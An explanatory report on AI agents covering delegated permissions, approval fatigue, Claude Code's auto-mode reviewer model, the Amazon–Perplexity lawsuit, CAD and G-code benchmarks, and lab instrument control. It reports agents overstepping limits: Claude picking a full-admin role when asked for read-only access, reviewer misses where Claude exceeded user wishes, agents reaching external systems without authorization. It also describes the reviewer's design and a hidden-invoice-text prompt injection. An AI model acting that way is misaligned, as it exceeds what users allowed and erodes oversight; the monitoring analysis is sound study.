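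Their proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and a related standard for logging in. The user issues a digitally signed credential that identifies her and the agent and lists what the agent may do. A service that receives it can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that she has allowed the action. The agent's rights are those that appear in all three of these sets:

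agent's rights = user's rights ∩ rights she delegates ∩ rights the service gives agents

If the furniture maker can pay up to $50,000 and lets her agent pay up to $1,000, but her bank caps agents at $500, the agent can pay up to $500. Even if she set the agent's limit at $100,000 by mistake, it couldn't pay more than she can.

The credential can also list an agent's weaknesses for the service. In another of South and colleagues' examples, an agent logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials and receives the patient's full record, including a specialist's video that it can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. If the credential had shown that the agent could read only text, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

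Delegating access gets harder when one agent passes work to another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent methods, describes credentials that use cryptography to ensure a second agent never receives more rights than the first. It also covers Bounded Agents, a method that tracks what an agent has already done in a session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. For instance, an agent that reads the customer list and then emails an outside address could leak the list, even if each action is fine on its own.

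Somebody still has to choose the right permissions, and a model may choose badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it.

None of this has a settled standard yet. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST sought comments on how to identify and authorize agents, audit their actions, and make it hard to deny responsibility for those actions (NIST, 2026). The draft drew more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate the technology.

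### Clicking "approve"

A coding agent's harness can always allow a tool, forbid it, or ask the user each time (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*). A typical project might let the agent read files freely, require approval before it changes one, and forbid internet access. A developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, which makes it less risky to skip approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

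Approval prompts take less setup, but people stop reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe.

Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

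Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The company reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the other two figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

With auto mode already on, these testers would have caught only six more commands. The comparison probably favors auto mode, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also designed both the study and the product. Still, a drop to 5% is hard to explain without fatigue.

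Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This may be partly because a plan contains more to disagree with, but the difference also suggests that a few approvals at important points protect users better than hundreds of small ones. The furniture maker's partner will probably review one large payment a week carefully, but he might not if the agent sent him 80 a day.

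### A model as the approver

In auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the tool results, which might contain hostile instructions. For example, an invoice could include hidden text that directs the agent to send the money to a different account. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and a separate filter screens incoming text for it.

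When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

In an earlier test, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse than having a person carefully check every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

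Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps, so an automated reviewer would also check office work on those plans by default.

Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people let Claude Code run without manual approval more often as they gained experience. The study acknowledges that some of this increase may come from users changing a default they never liked. In the longest sessions, the agent worked on its own for more than 40 minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That works well for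 code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but interrupting an agent after it has paid the wrong supplier doesn't reverse the payment.

### Whose permission counts?

The furniture maker can let an agent use her own permissions, but an online shop may not want the agent there. Websites can try to keep agents out by publishing a request in a file called robots.txt, setting puzzles such as CAPTCHAs, or blocking visitors by their user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or other program identifies itself. An agent can ignore the request in robots.txt, and blocking by user-agent string works only if the agent gives its name there.

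Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over an assistant that can shop for users in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store, but Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

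On March 9, 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop its AI shopping bots from accessing Amazon. She found that Amazon would probably win its case because it had not authorized the access, even if its customers had allowed it, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). An appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

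On August 4 the appeals court threw the order out. The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that "whoever" means a person or a company and that the assistant is a tool, so the customer is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. They receive screenshots and send back instructions, which does not by itself count as access. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping.

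In ruling against Amazon over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court interpreted the word "access" in two laws, on the evidence it had. It left open whether Perplexity might, in other circumstances, control the assistant closely enough that Perplexity itself would count as accessing Amazon. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore overstates the ruling in claiming that it leaves retailers facing agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar".

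On September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a message that unauthorized agents violate its conditions of use. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rely on contract law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On December 1 the district judge narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

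Amazon argues that shopping agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also objects that Meta's Muse appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent can use them without seeing them. Perplexity, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing who is using its customers' accounts, but it also sells its own AI agents. Perplexity's assistant could already find and buy products, so better code wouldn't have settled the dispute.

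### Proposals for agent payments

Card networks and technology companies have proposed ways for agents to pay openly. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which followed in September, the buyer signs a digital mandate, such as "running shoes, size 9, up to $120", so that the seller and the card company can later check what the buyer authorized. The same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol for buying products inside a chat. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October, helps shops tell approved shopping agents from other automated visitors.

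These proposals would put the spending limit outside the model, as South and colleagues want. A signed mandate could also help settle a dispute over whether the buyer or the agent chose the wrong shoes. But a shop has to agree to take part, and one that wants customers to see its own pages can still block agents.

### Rules that people can relax

People set all these limits and can change them. They have a strong reason to loosen them, since an agent with no access is of little use. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Many have also given it standing permission to run any Python program. Anthropic treats this as equivalent to allowing any command, because a Python program can do almost anything the shell can.

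Companies also have a reason to relax permission rules. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the users who chose it may have been more productive anyway. Today's permission settings therefore can't be relied on as a lasting barrier.

But people can relax some limits much more easily than others. A programmer can turn off the prompts with one setting, and doing so mostly puts his own work at risk. The furniture maker can't turn off her bank's fraud checks, because the bank has legal duties and may have to cover the loss. She needs her partner's agreement to remove him as second approver, and only Amazon can decide to allow agents in its store. The figures on coding agents come from users who could decide for themselves, so they are little evidence of how quickly banks, regulators and competitors will relax their limits.

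Conversely, an agent may not respect a limit that people want to keep. Agents from several laboratories reached external systems without authorization in 2026, so a formal limit constrains an agent only as far as someone enforces it.

Relaxing a limit makes the agent more likely to get into the system, but it can also make the result less likely to be right. For example, a partner who has to approve a change of suppliers might not only ask the reason for it but also notice that the bank details on the invoice don't match those in the contract.

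## Can a model that writes code design and make physical objects?

An agent can design a part without asking anyone, whereas paying a new supplier takes other people's consent. Suppose the furniture maker wants a small plate to hold the steel shaft on which a tabletop tilts. Her agent can write a program that defines the plate, and a 3D printer can make it overnight. Current models design simple parts well, but they are much less reliable when a part has dozens of dimensions or has to move against other parts. Even a correct file can produce a plate that doesn't fit the shaft.

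### A part as a program

Parametric CAD (computer-aided design) defines a shape by named dimensions and the operations that build it. Designers usually pick those operations from menus, but CadQuery, a Python library, and OpenSCAD, a separate language, let them write the operations as text. As *IndustryForge-27B* (2026) puts it, a line of code replaces the "extrude" button, which turns a flat outline into a solid. This is the plate in CadQuery:

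```python
import cadquery as cq

hole = 10.0                    # diameter of the shaft hole, in mm

plate = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")         # start on a flat plane
    .box(60, 40, 5)            # length, width and thickness in mm
    .faces(">Z").workplane()   # move to the top face
    .hole(hole)                # cut a hole through the centre
)
cq.exporters.export(plate, "plate.step")
```

To make the hole larger, the agent changes one number and runs the script again. It can also have the program measure the part's volume, which should be 11,607 cubic millimetres (12,000 for the solid plate minus 393 for the hole).

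*RocketSmith* (Pak, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) uses scripts instead of AI systems that generate a 3D shape directly, as an image generator does with a picture. Those systems have to regenerate the whole shape for any small change, while editing a script leaves everything else as it was. If a script attempts an impossible operation, it also stops with an error that gives the geometric reason, so the model can fix the script.

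### From script to object

When the script runs, software called a geometry kernel carries out the operations and computes a solid with exact surfaces. The script can save the solid as a STEP file, which keeps those surfaces, or as an STL file, which approximates them with a mesh of small triangles.

For 3D printing, a program called a slicer divides the solid into thin layers and works out the nozzle's path through each one. For milling, in which a spinning cutter removes metal from a block, other software plans which cutters to use, which sides to cut from and how deep to cut. Both programs then write G-code, the command language of most such machines. For example, `G1 X20 Y10 F1200` moves the tool straight to the point where X is 20 mm and Y is 10 mm, at 1,200 mm a minute.

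The machine's controller turns each line of code into motor movements. Somebody then measures the finished part, which is the first check of the hole against the real shaft.

### How models learn to write CAD

The simplest method is to describe the part to a general model and ask for code. *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design and Manufacturing?* (2023) tested this approach with GPT-4 at every stage from specification to manufacturing instructions, and found that the model was useful but had limits.

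Another method is fine-tuning, which here means training an existing model further on pairs of descriptions and shapes. *Text2CAD* (2024) paired descriptions with sequences of CAD commands. *Text-to-CadQuery* (2025) fine-tuned language models to write Python instead, and even its smallest, with 124 million parameters, did better than Text2CAD's model. To create training examples for *CAD-Coder* (2025), researchers had another language model write several programs for each description, ran the programs, and compared the results with the correct shape. They then trained CAD-Coder with a reward for geometric accuracy.

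A third method is to let the model inspect and correct its work. Pak and colleagues use an earlier system, CADSmith, which first repairs Python errors, then measures the solid's size and volume and has a second model look at rendered images of it. On 100 test prompts, this raised the share of programs that ran from 95% to 100% and cut the average error in shape from 28.37 to 0.74. According to *Ortho2CAD* (2026), repeated passes also help general models that work from engineering drawings. After such passes, GPT-5.5 had valid code for every drawing in four test sets.

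### What the scores measure

Researchers usually report three measures. The share of valid solids counts the programs that run and produce a solid. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how far the generated shape and the correct one overlap:

IoU = volume inside both shapes ÷ volume inside at least one of them

Identical shapes in the same position score 1. CADSmith's figures of 28.37 and 0.74 are Chamfer distances, which compare surfaces instead. A program scatters points over both surfaces, finds the distance from each point to the nearest one on the other surface, and averages these distances in both directions. A lower value means the surfaces match more closely.

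A useless part can do well on all three. The plate is made for its hole, but the hole is a tiny fraction of the plate's volume. If the agent left out the hole, the plate would still be a valid solid with an IoU of 0.967 (11,607 ÷ 12,000). If it drew the hole at 9.8 mm instead of 10.0 mm, the IoU would be 0.999, but a 9.9 mm shaft wouldn't fit.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score shapes, so a model could look better on one than on another without drawing any better. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) scales every shape to a box of standard size before it computes Chamfer distance, so an otherwise correct plate drawn in inches instead of millimetres would get a perfect score. It also gives models up to three retries and leaves any remaining invalid shapes out of its averages, whereas *Ortho2CAD* counts invalid shapes as an IoU of zero.

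### Valid shapes that miss the brief

*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tested whether eight models could write programs that produce correct parts, giving each model one attempt at each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, but only 432 of those met the brief's dimensions and basic manufacturing rules, such as a minimum wall thickness of 1 mm. The models couldn't see or fix their errors, and they included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

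The researchers also changed one named dimension in each program to see whether the part changed correctly. In one program, a dimension that should have set only the radius of a flange also moved the bolt holes and the base of a cone. At the smallest setting, simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference part. The part had looked fine at its original size, so the mistake might have gone unnoticed until someone reused the file.

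Newer models do better on *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), a benchmark from the CAD company gNucleus AI. Its 100 tasks use FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, and the agents can run and revise their code. The score for each task ranges from 0 to 1 and combines overall shape and named dimensions.

| Task | Best average score | System |
|---|---|---|
| Build a part from a written description | 55.5% | Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code |
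| Build a part, then a modified version | 44.4% | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | 84.7% | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code |

With Claude Code, Opus 5.5 scored 22 points higher than Opus 5 on drawings but only three points higher on modified parts.

These percentages are averages of partial credit, so they don't mean that 84.7% of the parts were right. At least one of the 13 systems earned a perfect score on only 15 of the 100 tasks. The scoring can be harsh. One task was a plate with 86 dimensions, and the checker confirmed 74 of them in the version by Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. That version still scored zero, because ten failed dimensions are enough to reduce the score to zero. On another task, Fable 5.1 got all 44 listed dimensions of a connector right, but the overall shape scored only 0.265 out of 1. Some of that loss may be unfair, since a correct shape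 can lose points if the agent built it in a different way.

Of the two benchmarks, *CADEngBench* is the better guide to changing somebody else's design, at least for small changes, because it gave models a working file to edit. Models made 59% to 72% of the requested changes correctly but built only 5% to 30% of the parts from scratch. Modified parts were the hardest task in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, but agents there had to build the original first, and an error in either version lowered the score. Even in *CADEngBench*, success at editing depended heavily on the part's structure. In one set of parts, 247 of 248 edits succeeded on those built as a single independent body, but only 40% to 46% succeeded where earlier steps had joined, cut or combined several bodies.

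### Parts that have to move together

Most useful objects have more than one part. Singh and colleagues showed the models 120 pairs of parts and asked which surfaces meet and how the joint moves. The models' first choice of surfaces was right in 542 of 960 attempts, but only 143 of those also gave the right type of joint and the right role for each part. Of all attempts, 11.5% also passed a further test of the joint's position and motion.

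In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a harder and more practical test. They asked agents for 46 kinds of mechanism, including a nail clipper, a door latch, a bicycle and a coin sorter, and let them choose the designs. A design succeeded only if it did everything requested in a physics simulation and no parts passed through each other.

GPT-6 Astra produced one working mechanism out of 46 when given only the requirements, eight with a simulator and instructions for using it, and 22 with the researchers' full harness. The harness adapts a fixed set of functional tests to each design, runs them and shows the agent what failed and by how much. Grok 4.6 went from three to 10 to 19 under the same conditions.

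Detailed feedback helped Grok fix one of its door latches. The design passed 13 of 15 tests, but after the door closed, the latch rested on the edge of the metal plate instead of springing into the slot. The harness reported this, and Grok added a small shoulder that caught the plate. When the researchers had the harness report only a pass or a fail, Grok's total fell from 19 to eight. Astra's fell to zero, though partly because it usually stopped early and submitted unfinished work.

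Measurements seem to matter more than pictures. When the agent designing the mechanism couldn't see images, Astra still solved 20 tasks and Grok 18. Records of past failures also helped. Grok solved 36 tasks with up to eight attempts when it could read what had gone wrong before, but only 24 with eight independent attempts. Without such records, neither Astra nor Grok produced a working bicycle or alarm clock, even with the full harness.

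A mechanism can pass every test and still be unusable if the tests miss a requirement. In an example from *Towards Physically Grounded Articulated 3D Assets* (2026), a coding agent designed an object with a removable bowl and a selector tab. The object passed the simulator's collision and stability checks and 24 further tests. A reviewing agent then found that the bowl left only a 4.5 mm gap in front of the tab, too narrow for a finger.

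### Telling the machine what to cut

Printing a part usually needs little planning because the slicer does most of it. Milling needs much more because a cutter can reach only some surfaces from each side, so somebody has to turn the part over and clamp it again. Early language models weren't much help. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which even the better model could write G-code only for simple operations such as drilling. *GLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a small model to write G-code and added automatic checks of its output.

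*MillBill* (2026) compares two ways of using newer models. In one, an agent gets the part, the block of metal and a list of cutters, and writes all the code that produces the G-code. In the other, ordinary software computes every movement, and the language model only adjusts a standard plan, for example by choosing a different cutter or a shallower cut. The study simulates the machining of 100 parts and measures how much of each surface ends up within 0.1 mm of the design.

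| How the G-code was produced | Surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra writes the code | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 writes the code | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B writes the code | 7.9% |
| MillBill, with Qwen3.8-27B adjusting the plan | 97.4% |
| MillBill, with the standard plan and no model | 97.0% |

Qwen's own programs left less of the surface correct than the uncut block, where 10.6% was already correct. The same model got the best result inside MillBill, but nearly all of that result came from the ordinary software, and the model added only 0.4 percentage points.

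This is evidence against having a model write everything from scratch when reliable software already exists. But Astra came close to MillBill with a budget of $2 per part and no feedback on its programs, while MillBill could simulate its work and try up to three times. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, Astra was slightly ahead, at 90.2% to MillBill's 89.3%.

None of the systems cut any metal. The simulation leaves out clamps, vibration, tool wear and the slight bending of a cutter under load. A program that scores well could therefore drive the cutter into a clamp. A part can also be ruined despite a high average, because a gouge of a few square millimetres may be where a bearing has to sit. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) proposes mathematical proofs of safety for such programs, which would be useful wherever an error can break a machine.

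Circuit boards can also be designed in code. A board's design is a list of components and connections plus the position of every copper track, and the factory receives it as text files. Design software can check that the tracks match the list and aren't too close together, but a board that passes those checks can still overheat or pick up interference.

### What people have built and tested

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulation, but Pak and colleagues built and launched four hobby rockets. Three of the researchers specified a motor and some constraints for Claude Code. The agent designed each rocket in a flight simulator, wrote a script for each main part, and used a slicer to estimate the weights. The researchers then printed the parts, adjusted them to fit, and assembled the rockets.

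All four rockets flew stably in May 2026. The two that carried altimeters reached 276 and 479 metres, a little over 80% of the predicted heights. Two of the four came back fit to fly again. In the third, the small charge that releases the parachute split the printed body. In the fourth, the parachute section never separated, and the rocket hit the ground at high speed.

The flight simulator had predicted stability well and height fairly well. But it models only a rocket's path, so it could not predict the two failures, which depended on whether printed parts would hold or separate when the charge went off. It is also unclear from four rockets how much of the success was due to the agent, since experienced people reviewed and corrected its work throughout.

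Other physical tests have been smaller. Zhang and colleagues printed several of their mechanisms, including a counter, a timer and a combination lock, but present them as examples and give no success rate. *AgentsCAD* (2026) adapts designs to make them easier to print and checks the result by printing it. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes a gorilla-shaped robot that an agent designed and researchers printed and fitted with eight motors. These objects show that a script can be turned into a finished part, but how often this works without human correction is still unknown.

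### The hole that prints too small

The furniture maker's shaft measures 9.9 mm, and the agent's script gives the plate a 10.0 mm hole, which leaves 0.1 mm to spare in the design. But printed holes often come out smaller than drawn, because molten plastic spreads a little and shrinks as it cools. If her hole comes out at 9.8 mm, the shaft will be 0.1 mm too wide and will jam.

The script was correct, so no error message appears. The agent can fix the problem once it knows the size of the printed hole. The hole has to allow for the shaft, the gap that lets the shaft turn, and the amount by which the printer makes holes too small:

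```python
shaft = 9.9        # measured with calipers, in mm
clearance = 0.2    # gap that lets the shaft turn
undersize = 0.2    # measured on this printer with this plastic

hole = shaft + clearance + undersize   # 10.3 mm
```

If the printer again takes off 0.2 mm, the hole comes out at 10.1 mm and the shaft turns freely.

The agent can write this formula unaided and suggest a typical clearance, but it can't work out the value of `undersize` from the design. *MUSE* (2026), a benchmark for designs with several parts, has a model write the scoring criteria for each design and gives that model a table that puts the tolerance of 3D printing at 0.05 to 0.50 mm. If this printer made holes 0.05 mm too small, a hole drawn at 10.3 mm would leave a gap of 0.35 mm, and the tabletop would wobble. If it made them 0.50 mm too small, the hole would be 9.8 mm and the shaft would jam again.

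So the furniture maker has to print a test piece. The agent can write a script for a strip with five holes, with designed diameters from 9.9 to 10.7 mm in steps of 0.2 mm. She prints it with the same plastic, settings and hole orientation as the plate, then measures each hole and tries the shaft in it. If the 10.3 mm hole fits best, the agent uses that diameter in the plate's script. That diameter may no longer be right if she changes the plastic or the nozzle, and a workshop with a different printer would need its own test strip.

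## Can a model run laboratory instruments through code?

The furniture maker printed her test strip by machine and measured the holes by hand. Many laboratories have machines for both steps, so an agent could in principle make a sample, measure it and try again without anyone handling the sample. Current models can do this once people have connected the instruments, stocked them and set safe limits. In some of the best-known projects, though, the model only chose what to test, and people or ordinary software wrote the instrument commands.

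### Every instrument has its own software

Suppose a laboratory wants to know how much of a drug it takes to kill a type of cancer cell. A liquid handler, a robot with pipettes, fills a row of small wells in a plastic plate, halving the drug's concentration from one well to the next. After the cells have been exposed to the drug for a day, a robotic arm carries the plate to a plate reader, which measures the light from each well to determine how many cells have survived. Plotting survival against concentration gives a dose-response curve.

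The three machines may come from three manufacturers, each with its own software and commands, so someone has to write a program that connects them. Anthropic estimates that a laboratory or factory typically needs weeks, if not months, to set up and integrate its hardware. At the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus, scientists ran a single microscope rig with seven vendor programs that had no shared interface.

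A language model can help run laboratory instruments because it can read their documentation and write the commands. An early example was Coscientist, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in Nature in December 2023. Its GPT-4 planner broke a chemical goal into steps, looked up how the hardware worked, and sent commands to liquid handlers and a cloud laboratory. Its developers demonstrated it on six tasks, according to *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024). But in *AutoLabs* (2026), Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues object that evaluations of such systems tend to measure only whether the whole task succeeded, so they reveal little about how and how often the systems fail.

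### The Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which began as a collaboration with Janelia. The standard works with models from any company, and Anthropic plans to make it open source. Anthropic says MHS cuts integration work to hours or minutes.

Each device has a driver that accepts the same basic commands. "Read" returns a value such as the current temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also announces the device on the network in a standard format, so an agent can find it without a separate translation program.

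An agent needs more than commands to use a device safely. To move a robotic arm, for example, it may need to know the arm's weight, which might be written only in a paper manual. Users can add such facts to the driver as tags in ordinary language, or have an agent interview them about the equipment. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

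The agent can control devices through MCP, the command line or code files. For a long procedure such as the drug experiment, it can write a single program. This simplified version uses invented command names:

```python
import time

incubator.write("temperature", 37)     # in °C
while abs(incubator.read("temperature") - 37) > 0.5:
    time.sleep(5)                      # wait, then check again

arm.write("move_plate", "incubator")
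time.sleep(24 * 3600)                  # leave the cells for a day
arm.write("move_plate", "reader")
light = reader.read("luminescence")
```

If the incubator's heater is broken, the loop never ends, so a careful agent would add a time limit. The driver can catch other mistakes. If the reference file sets a maximum of 60 °C, the driver rejects a command to heat to 370 °C. But such limits mainly protect the equipment, and the driver would still accept 47 °C, which could kill the cells before the drug does.

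MHS doesn't yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface, such as an old balance that only shows the weight on its display. Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add drivers to such devices.

A few partners have reported early results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before by having an agent coordinate a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. At the University of Washington, an agent monitors a machine that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling, and stops it at the right moment. Genentech automated a standard protein test, though Claude needed guidance from the company's researchers to trace errors to foaming samples rather than software bugs.

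These are the partners' own results, and Anthropic selected them for its announcement. The Carnegie Mellon figure also measures only speed, and producing a curve faster is useful only if the curve is as accurate as the old one.

### A laser that recovers by itself

QuEra, which builds quantum computers from individual atoms, has published more detail about its pilot. The company controls the atoms with lasers that must hold an exact frequency. Vibration and temperature changes keep pushing the frequency off target, and electronic feedback corrects it. Engineers call the laser "locked" while the feedback holds the frequency on target.

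A strong disturbance can make the laser jump to a different frequency and stay there. It then looks locked but can't be used to control the atoms. An expert has to sweep a coarse control far enough to bring the laser back, ease off at the right moment, and check the result against an absolute wavelength reference.

According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), a team with skills in lasers, software, algorithms and testing had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script that could handle only the failures they had thought of. QuEra then used MHS to give Claude control of a test system worth about $700,000. Claude proposed a recovery method, tried it on the laser, read the measurements and revised the method, including overnight.

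This work produced a fixed program that runs without a model, like the compiled office procedures of Trooskens and colleagues. QuEra tested it by causing each of seven kinds of disturbance 100 times, without indicating which kind it was. The program restored the right frequency in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%). Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds if the laser had kept its wavelength and about 10 to 14 seconds in the hardest cases, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert.

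QuEra traces all five failures to the same equipment condition. The program correctly reported each failure. Unlike the Odoo agent, it had a direct measurement of what people wanted, and it couldn't report success until the wavelength matched.

The laser also jumped 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the program recovered it every time. These cases are valuable because nobody chose them, but they don't confirm the 99.3% figure. A program that failed 7% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of recovering the laser all 43 times (0.93⁴³).

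Claude also tuned the feedback, which has 12 settings that affect one another. It evaluated about 12,500 combinations and reduced the remaining frequency noise by a factor of five. The lock had been dropping 1.6 times an hour, but with the new settings it didn't drop at all in a 19-hour test.

Claude's settings matched an experienced specialist's across most of the range when used on an instrument that Claude hadn't used for the tuning. The settings also removed a source of noise that didn't show up on the specialist's usual instruments. Unlike the recovery program, the tuning process still needs a model.

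QuEra's engineers set the scope of the work, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. The laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov stopped Claude more than once before it pursued something that looked right but wasn't. The pilot also took weeks, so it isn't evidence that Claude builds a first controller faster than people do. Claude saved time later, when it tuned the laser for a second wavelength in one night. All of this was on a test system, and QuEra had not yet moved the recovery program to its live machines.

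Other researchers have kept language models involved while the equipment runs. In *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, agents planned and ran experiments on a superconducting quantum processor for hours. The agents produced entangled quantum states about as well as human experimenters.

A laser suits an agent unusually well because it gives feedback almost immediately, as a program does, and because the test system could reverse any setting that broke the lock.

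### When the model only chooses the mixture

Biology is usually slower. Cell-free protein synthesis makes a protein without living cells, using a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients. Each reaction takes about 20 hours. Running 12,500 of them one after another would take 28 years, so laboratories run many at the same time.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston to make this process cheaper. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 chose 78 mixtures for each plate, the laboratory made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The six rounds covered 480 plates and almost 30,000 different mixtures. OpenAI's total of more than 36,000 is close to the paper's count for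 all the work.

Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols, and GPT-5 designed the experiments but didn't write the instrument commands. A program checked that each design followed the rules and that the laboratory could carry it out. Only two of the 480 plates had serious flaws. On one, GPT-5 had converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. The program accepted the design, and the laboratory filled the wells with glucose and ribose but none of the other ingredients GPT-5 had intended. The wells produced no protein.

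The best mixture made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published result of $698, and yielded 27% more per litre. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory had set the earlier record, called it "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American. The work was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when SynBioBeta reported it.

It is unclear how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. Cell extract and DNA make up more than 90% of the cost of Jewett's mixture. Ginkgo's standard reaction used at least a sixth less of each, and the instruments added the same amounts to every well. This reduction alone would lower the cost per litre by at least 15%, although GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that worked well with less of both.

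Costs fell sharply and yields rose in the fourth round. Ginkgo had just improved its DNA and cell extract, and GPT-5 had gained internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed results and the paper describing Jewett's mixture. Because these changes coincided, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The $422 figure also comes from small tubes, which staff handled by hand, not from the plates that the robots used for screening. The best mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the plates, probably because reactions there got less oxygen.

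### Turning a request into robot instructions

In AutoLabs, a system from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a chemist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a group of agents turns the description into steps for a liquid handler called Big Kahuna. The easiest of its five test experiments involves preparing eight vials with 5 to 50 milligrams of naphthalene in methanol, capping them, and mixing them for ten minutes. The hardest is a timed chemical synthesis on several plates.

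The model writes each step in a simple fixed format, and ordinary code converts the steps into the robot's file. Panapitiya and colleagues chose this design because a model writing such a long file uses many tokens and can make mistakes, whereas rule-based conversion was perfectly accurate. In MillBill, ordinary software also handled the cutter's movements.

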